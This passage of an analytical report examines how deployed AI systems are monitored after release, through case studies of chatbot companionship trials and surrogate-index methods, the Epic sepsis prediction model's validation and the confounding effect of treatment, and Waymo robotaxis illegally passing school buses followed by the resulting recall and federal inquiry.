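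The randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues also found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people may use a chatbot more as they become lonelier. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomise the time people spend with the chatbot. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

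*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more inclined to build a relationship, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

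They made five versions and randomly assigned participants to them. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. About 89% of participants finished. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones.

| Outcome | Warmer minus colder | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 points | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
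| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 points | Gap grew slightly |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 points | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |

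A one-session test would have favoured the warmer versions by a wide margin. They were still ahead after four weeks, but most of their advantage had disappeared as people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the two would have met at about the 32nd session, in the seventh week. Judging by Google's curves, trends like these are more likely to level off, but nobody followed the participants long enough to find out.

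Attachment followed a different pattern. People were sadder at the end of their conversations with the warmer models and more interested in AI companionship afterwards, but their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer model rather than a colder one, one more person developed this pattern. The estimate is fragile because it rests on a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

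The subject of conversation also mattered a little. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. This gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing personal matters. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with this group, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off.

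This single-exposure group partly serves the same purpose as Google's daily group, since its members used the same models without a month of prior use. A single conversation with a warmer model had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so the effect in the main trial seems to require repeated conversations. But Google assigned cookies to its groups at random, whereas Kirk and colleagues recruited the two sets of people separately from one pool, so comparisons between the sets are weaker than comparisons within either set.

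Four weeks is in line with other work. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which describes a three-week trial, reports that earlier studies lasted three to five weeks and cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. Evidence over much longer periods comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The study did not randomly assign chatbot use, so it has the same weakness as Fang and colleagues' finding on heavy use.

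### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

No developer can wait months before every release. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore devised the surrogate index, which estimates a long-term effect from a short experiment. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), S stands for the early measures, such as ratings and return visits in the first fortnight, X for what the developer knew about each user beforehand, and Y for the later outcome. The developer takes older data in which both S and Y are known and works out the average later outcome for people with given early measures and characteristics:

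μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

It then calculates μ for everyone in the new experiment. In a simple randomised test, the estimated long-term effect is the average μ among users of the new version minus the average among users of the old one.

Three conditions must hold. Assignment in the experiment must be random, at least among people with the same X. The relationship between S, X and Y must be the same in the older data as among the new participants. And once S and X are known, the version a person used must not help predict Y. This last condition, called surrogacy, requires that the new version affect Y only through the early measures.

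Suppose that in older data the average well-being score after six months was 40 + 2S, where S is a user's enjoyment of the chatbot in the first week. A new version raises enjoyment from 5 to 6. It also leads people to see their friends less, which lowers well-being by 3 points without affecting enjoyment.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment in the first week | 5 | 6 | +1 |
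| Well-being that the index predicts | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Actual well-being after six months | 50 | 49 | −1 |

The index gives the wrong sign, and a larger experiment would only make the developer more confident in it. Adding an early measure of time spent with friends would help if it captured the rest of the effect. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that even this may not be enough. If something else, such as having more free time, makes some people both more enthusiastic at the start and better off later, the older data will overstate how much an increase in enthusiasm helps.

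The method has worked in practice. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index gave estimates after the first month that researchers could not distinguish from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. This was a comparatively easy case, though, because long-term revenue includes early revenue. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

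Chatbots look like a hard case because a new model keeps affecting people after the early measurement ends, so some of its effect cannot have come through what was measured. The British trial gives another reason for caution: warmer models raised early enjoyment but left well-being unchanged. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a platform needs at least a few long experiments to find out whether it can trust its index.

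### The price of a long trial

Holding users back from a new version denies them any improvement in it and requires engineers to keep the old version running, so platforms tend to reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes. They also usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction. These practices make long experiments a poor sample for learning about serious harm. If the new version contains a safety fix, a long holdback may be hard to justify at all.

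Models also change faster than long trials can finish. A three-month treatment followed by a post-period would barely have fitted between the late-March version of GPT-4o and the release of GPT-5 in August. Companies often keep the holdback group on the original version while they continue updating everyone else's, but the result then reflects a series of changes, and it is difficult to tell which was responsible.

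Kirk and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing a trait, relationship-seeking, instead of a product. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28 on their scale, where 0 is the unaltered Llama and 1 is the warmest version. Engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5. Their result may therefore still apply after Llama-3.1-70B is replaced, if people respond to warmth in a larger and more capable model in much the same way.

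Longer studies lose more participants. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) kept 76% of its 110 participants for four weeks, without the staff and budget of the British trial. Only 37% of the Character.AI users (439 of 1,182) answered the second survey a year later. Dropout makes the results less precise, but the more serious problem is that people who have been harmed may be more or less likely to reply than others. *Living with AI Companions* applies a statistical correction for this, which depends on correctly modelling who replies.

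The number of people required depends mainly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. With n people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

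For an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the size that Kirk and colleagues found for personal conversations, the formula gives 15.7/0.0036, or about 4,360 people in each group. The developer must start with about 4,900 in each group if 11% drop out, and nearly 11,800 if 63% do. The formula applies to a single analysis at the end of the trial. A developer that checks every day needs a sequential test to avoid extra false alarms.

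If everyone outside the holdback group has the new version and the developer can measure all of them, their average is almost exact, so the holdback needs only half as many people, about 2,180. Adjusting for people's scores before the trial also reduces the number needed, because it removes much of the noise. This adjustment let Kirk and colleagues detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations with around 900 people on each subject. Their margin of error was 0.05, but would have been about 0.09 without it.

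Fang and colleagues, who reported a null result, had about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups. By the same formula, without adjustment, the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjustment would lower that figure, but they could still easily have missed effects as small as the one in the British trial.

Detecting rare harms requires far larger groups. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new model raised that share to 0.08%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), here about 0.0007, so a holdback compared with all other users would need 2.8² × 0.0007/0.0001², or roughly 550,000 people. That is less than 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users behind the estimate. A holdback would also reduce the problem of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags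 healthy users equally often in both groups, the errors add noise but cancel out when the groups are compared. They would not cancel out if the new model changed how healthy people write to it.

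## A sepsis warning model in hospitals: outcomes recorded on site and altered by treatment

Unlike a chatbot developer, a hospital routinely records its patients' test results, treatments and deaths, so it can check a model's predictions against what happened. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops.

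Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, which combines weighted risk factors into a single estimate. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 and updated the score several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score at which the software alerted staff. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by June 2021, when a team at the University of Michigan published an independent test.

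### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

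The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one case. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it did flag, and the remaining 183 were only about 7% of all sepsis cases.

Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis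 was not the one that matters to patients.

A missed prediction is not necessarily a harm, because a doctor may recognise the sepsis without help. The study measured accuracy and does not show that the model injured anyone. The model could plausibly cause harm if doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance, or stop reading alerts because so many are false.

### Predictions made after doctors had begun to act

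A sepsis model is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the first version of the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. In the table, sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

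| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of action were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can rise in sepsis. In 85% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor was already worried. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

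Early predictions are also harder because the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Under the same restriction, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's fall may therefore reflect the difficulty of early prediction, though neither model was of much use at that stage.

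Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. That claim is compatible with the Michigan results. A lactate test was the first sign of action in nearly half the cases, and an alert that arrives between that test and the antibiotics could still speed up treatment. The strictest version of the evaluation does not count this benefit. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

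### Other hospitals and a second version

The first version's accuracy varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier outside tests, although some of that spread comes from differences in method. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

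Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after they had switched. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which the hospitals kept running silently on the same patients. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

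These results are much better, but false alarms are still common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold score was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of their first evaluation and had no blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

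In late 2018, Michigan began to accumulate the records that would reveal the first version's weakness. Its own researchers published their results in June 2021, roughly two and a half years later. The follow-up study indicates that Michigan replaced the old version in November 2024, more than three years after that publication. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

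### Why the hospital is the right place to look, and a hard one

Epic could see the model's inputs and scores only where customers shared them, whereas Michigan had every score, every patient's later course and the number of patients without sepsis. The researchers could therefore calculate error rates without waiting for complaints. A doctor who treats a patient the model missed has little reason to report a software fault, so passive surveillance would probably have found much less.

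Hospitals still have to wait 30 days to check a model's prediction of 30-day survival. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well such a model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning of problems. This shortens the wait, but it could miss a decline that affects only predictions of later deaths.

Small hospitals also have to wait longer for enough cases to detect a problem. If the share of sepsis cases a model catches drops from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 190 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the formula used earlier for trials. Michigan saw around 250 cases a month, so it could find the problem within weeks. A hospital with 20 cases a month would need more than nine months.

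Even then, hospitals may disagree about what counts as sepsis. Besides billing codes and the CDC's criteria, researchers often use Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* identified suspected infection by a body fluid culture together with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore never enters the data as a case, and the miss isn't counted against the doctor or the model.

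The recorded onset can also be too late to serve as a target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted the recorded onset three hours ahead could still be four hours late by the clinicians' standard.

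Few hospitals do this work. Kamran and colleagues needed clinical analysts and engineers to check by hand that their software had found the right treatment orders, and many hospitals cannot spare such a team. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

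### How successful treatment hides a good model

A hospital that does have the staff faces another problem, because its doctors act on the predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 40 from deteriorating. The hospital then records only 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of whom the model had flagged.

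| Measure | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Precision | 80/200 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stayed well | 780/800 = 97.5% | 780/800 = 97.5% |

The 40 patients whom the treatment saved look like false alarms, so the model appears worse as the treatment improves. If doctors had saved all 80 patients, its recorded sensitivity and precision would both be zero. Only the last row stays the same, because the alerts did not change the care of patients who had no alert.

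A weaker model with a useless treatment could produce the same records. In that case, 60 patients would deteriorate with or without treatment, and the model would flag 40 of them among its 200 alerts. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation was right.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used the records behind a published hospital model to simulate doctors treating some of the patients it flagged, with varying success. The model did not change, but its measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24. At 0.24, patients who deteriorated usually had lower scores than those who did not, because the simulated doctors had rescued most of the patients with high scores.

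Retraining the model on such records may harm patients. If the 200 flagged patients all have similar readings, the retrained model will estimate their risk at 20%, the rate in the records, although their true risk without treatment is 40%. If the hospital alerts staff at a risk of 30%, the model will stop flagging patients like them. Doctors will then no longer give them the extra treatment, and 100 of the next 1,000 patients will deteriorate instead of 60.

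Treatment decisions can also bias the results in the model's favor. If doctors withheld intensive treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients would die and the model would look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUROC remains good. A sepsis alert may also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later use to identify sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring, but the old version was already generating alerts during the comparison period.

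The first version's low score in Michigan in 2021 probably reflected poor accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* suggests that successful treatment might help explain such scores, which is possible in principle but unlikely in this case. According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have triggered an alert, and their own analysis, which included them, gave a similar AUROC.

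### Ways to recover the true performance

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for a randomly chosen holdback group of patients. Ansari and colleagues accept that this gives accurate estimates but object that it may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on the tool. In the example above, the hospital would need about 246 patients in the holdback group who deteriorate to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points. The alerts would have saved 40% of them, or about 98 people. The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether the alerts help, as with the first Epic model.

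Hospitals can avoid part of this dilemma by running a model silently before they switch on its alerts, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends. Doctors do not see the predictions and so cannot react to them, which keeps the outcomes a fair test of the model. But the result applies only to the model and patients at that time, and the hospital can no longer test the model this way once the alerts begin. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care.

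Another approach is to ignore the model's accuracy and measure whether patients do better. This is closer to what matters, but Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may not improve because clinicians distrust the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer. Deaths may also fall because of the season or a change in other care. A review of sepsis alerts for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found 36 studies that compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced, with no separate comparison group. Their design could not rule out such explanations.

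Some researchers would add the doctor's treatment to the prediction model as another input, but doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Unless the model also includes everything that influenced the doctor's decision, it may associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk of patients whom the treatment has just made safer.

### Correcting for the treatment

Ansari and colleagues instead leave the model alone and correct the measured results. They estimate how much the model has changed the overall rate of deterioration, which they call CE(M), by comparing the effect of treatment after deployment with its effect before:

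CE(M) = (average effect on treated patients after × share treated after) − (average effect on treated patients before × share treated before)

In the example, nobody received the extra treatment before deployment. Afterwards 20% of patients received it, and it lowered their risk by 20 percentage points on average (40 out of 200). CE(M) is therefore −0.20 × 0.20 = −0.04, or 40 fewer deteriorations per 1,000 patients. The correction for precision is

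true precision = recorded precision − CE(M) / share flagged

which gives 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40, the right answer. To correct sensitivity, the hospital adds the 40 prevented cases to the 60 in its records. The model missed 20 of those 100, so its sensitivity was 80%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how well treatment works. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 10 points instead of 20, it would calculate a precision of 30%. Such an error is likely when doctors treat the sickest patients and the records do not fully capture how sick they are, and no statistical test can prove that the records are complete. Ansari and colleagues show that the resulting error in precision shrinks when the model adds few treatments relative to its number of alerts. For example, if an intensive care unit is always full, the model can change who gets a bed but not how many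 people do.

The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. The Epic model issues a new score every 15 minutes, so the published version of the method doesn't fit it. The evidence so far comes from simulations with a million patients, in which the corrected figures were close to the true ones. The equations work when their assumptions hold, but this work has not yet shown that those assumptions hold in any hospital.

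### Watching for drift without waiting for outcomes

Hospitals can also monitor the data that enter the model. Drift is a change over time in those data, or in how they relate to the outcome, that may make a model less accurate. For example, a laboratory may replace its equipment, or a pandemic may bring in a different kind of patient. Input monitoring can detect such changes within days and is unaffected by what doctors do after an alert. However, some of the changes it detects don't make the model less accurate, and it would miss a new treatment that changed the outlook for patients whose readings look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues therefore want separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of accuracy, designed to need as few confirmed outcomes as possible.

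Process measures, such as the time from an alert to the first dose of antibiotics, are nearly as quick to collect. They can show that staff are ignoring the alerts, but not that the response helped patients. Close agreement between the model and its users may mean that they trust it too much. A hospital that rewarded fast prescribing could give antibiotics to many patients who didn't need them.

When a clinical system writes text, a hospital may use a second AI model to grade its output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that either model may change. It recommends regularly regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, because a change in the grades would show that the grader has changed. Old cases may not resemble current patients, so clinicians should also review new cases, including those whose output the grader rejected.

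### The FDA's consultation

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), focused on performance drift and how to detect changes in inputs and outputs. According to In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA also asked about data sources, how users and devices interact, and what should trigger a response.

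The request followed an advisory committee meeting in November 2024 and stated that it did not set out proposed or final regulatory expectations. The FDA already monitors drug safety through its Sentinel system, but the request did not impose comparable monitoring on AI devices. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians published in 2026, still says that surveillance of clinical AI is rarely funded and even more rarely mandated, and that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

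Monitoring for drift would have done little to reveal the first Epic model's poor performance. The 2021 study covered the model's first months of use at Michigan, when it was already performing badly, so there may have been no decline to detect. A silent trial on Michigan's own patients could have revealed the problem before clinicians saw the first alert.

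## Waymo robotaxis and school buses: violations recorded by someone else's cameras

In Austin, Texas, some of the best evidence of how Waymo's driverless taxis behaved around school buses belonged to the school district, which had no part in building or running the taxis. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, develops the driving software and owns the cars. State laws require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in 2025 and 2026. No one is known to have been injured in these incidents, so the harm was the danger to the children.

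### From a television report to a recall

In September 2025 the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, dates the event to 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car stopped, then crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance.

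The Atlanta incident led the Austin Independent School District to review footage from its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 have cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police said bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The footage showed violations going back to the first week of school in August.

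Waymo had been notified of these violations all along. The district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, in these cases Waymo, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains. But the district mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers that autumn, so a dozen to one company were easy to overlook. The cameras had recorded the violations weeks before anyone at the district recognised a pattern.

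NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Its opening document lists one incident, taken from the press, and none reported by the manufacturer. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. On 29 October the district's lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem immediately.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 10 December, gives the company's account of its response. On 30 October, the day after the district's letter, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a software fix outside the normal schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

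On 20 November the district wrote again. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counts 19 violations, including five after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district's conclusion that the updates were not working was premature, because the latest of the 19 violations took place on 14 November and the cars involved may not yet have had the fix.

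NHTSA had seen the letter. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs its defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asking whether it had paused service and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on 2 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it put the defect on the public record but did not change how the vehicles drove. Waymo stated in the recall filing that no collisions had occurred.

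### Why the cars raised no alarm

The defect described in Waymo's recall was in the software, so better cameras on the cars would not have prevented it. Waymo designed the software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to make room. The software treated this as the right manoeuvre, so it would not have reported a fault. An alarm triggered by a collision would not have gone off either.

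Waymo did find the defect in its own data, however. Its field monitoring identified a car that, on 22 September, slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the filing does not include a city and the two descriptions differ. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. Some check must therefore have compared the cars' movements with the position of stop arms, independently of what the driving software treated as correct. Waymo does not explain in its account how that check worked or whether the citations and the Atlanta video helped.

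The district's cameras were more useful for showing which violations Waymo's diagnosis didn't explain. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations need another explanation. Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the earliest predate the August software.

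The detection delay for the defect that Waymo recalled was about two months, from the wide release in mid-September to the end of the installation. The broader problem of cars passing stopped buses had a delay of at least six months from the first Atlanta case to the fix, and the violations continued after that.

### What the cameras recorded after the fix

The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The district's later totals are inconsistent. School Transportation News reported 24 citations as of mid-January, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 at the end of that month.

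| Date of count | Violations in Austin since August 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 12 | NewsNation |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Austin ISD |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | CBS News |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | School Transportation News |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 | Blad |

The first four figures are successive totals. The drop from 24 to 23 may reflect a correction or an older figure, but neither article explains it.

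Four or five more violations came to light in the two months after the fix, a period with only about five weeks of school. The district had previously recorded about 1.5 a week, so it would have expected about eight if nothing had improved. If the fix had eliminated only the 12 violations that Waymo attributed to the defect, the remaining rate would have produced about three. The actual number is compatible with either estimate. The cameras quickly showed that violations were continuing, but there was not yet enough data to tell how much the fix had helped.

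Testing the cars in a car park was less informative. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours in an Austin school car park, using seven buses of different makes provided by the district. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations occurred after the test. Even if the cars had made 100 approaches without an error, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 3% by the rule of three. The car park also had none of the traffic that surrounds a bus on a main road.

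On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus even though it had been repaired. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate. At about 7:55 a.m., the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on East Oltorf Street. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it.

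The November software fix addressed cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, but it could not prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer. The district's cameras recorded whether a car stayed stopped, regardless of the cause, which makes an independent sensor a good test of whether the whole service has become safer. Working out what to repair next also required Waymo's records, because the bus cameras could not capture the exchange with the remote worker.

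### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports. The district had reported a new citation within two weeks of the fix, but the query came almost a year after it.

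The agency's statement is hard to reconcile with the public counts. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by mid-November 2025. By the end of January, Austin had recorded four or five more and Atlanta three more. If NHTSA counted all 25 earlier cases, it would need at least 26 later ones for a majority. It may know of incidents that the districts have not published, or it may have left out some of the earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential and lists eight Austin citations separately.

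Even if most of the violations did happen after the fix, that would not prove the fix had failed. If there was one violation a week during the ten weeks before it and one every two weeks during the 24 school weeks after it, there would be ten violations before and 12 after, even though the fix had halved the rate. NHTSA's query requests evidence, and the agency has not yet found the fix inadequate.

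Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is strong evidence of progress, at least in Austin. Even at one violation every two weeks, the cameras would have recorded about nine in the roughly 18 weeks of school between the end of March and the query, and the chance of recording none would be about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that the cameras kept working and that Waymo's cars met as many buses as before. The district could confirm the claim by publishing its own count.

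### How often the cars met a stopped bus

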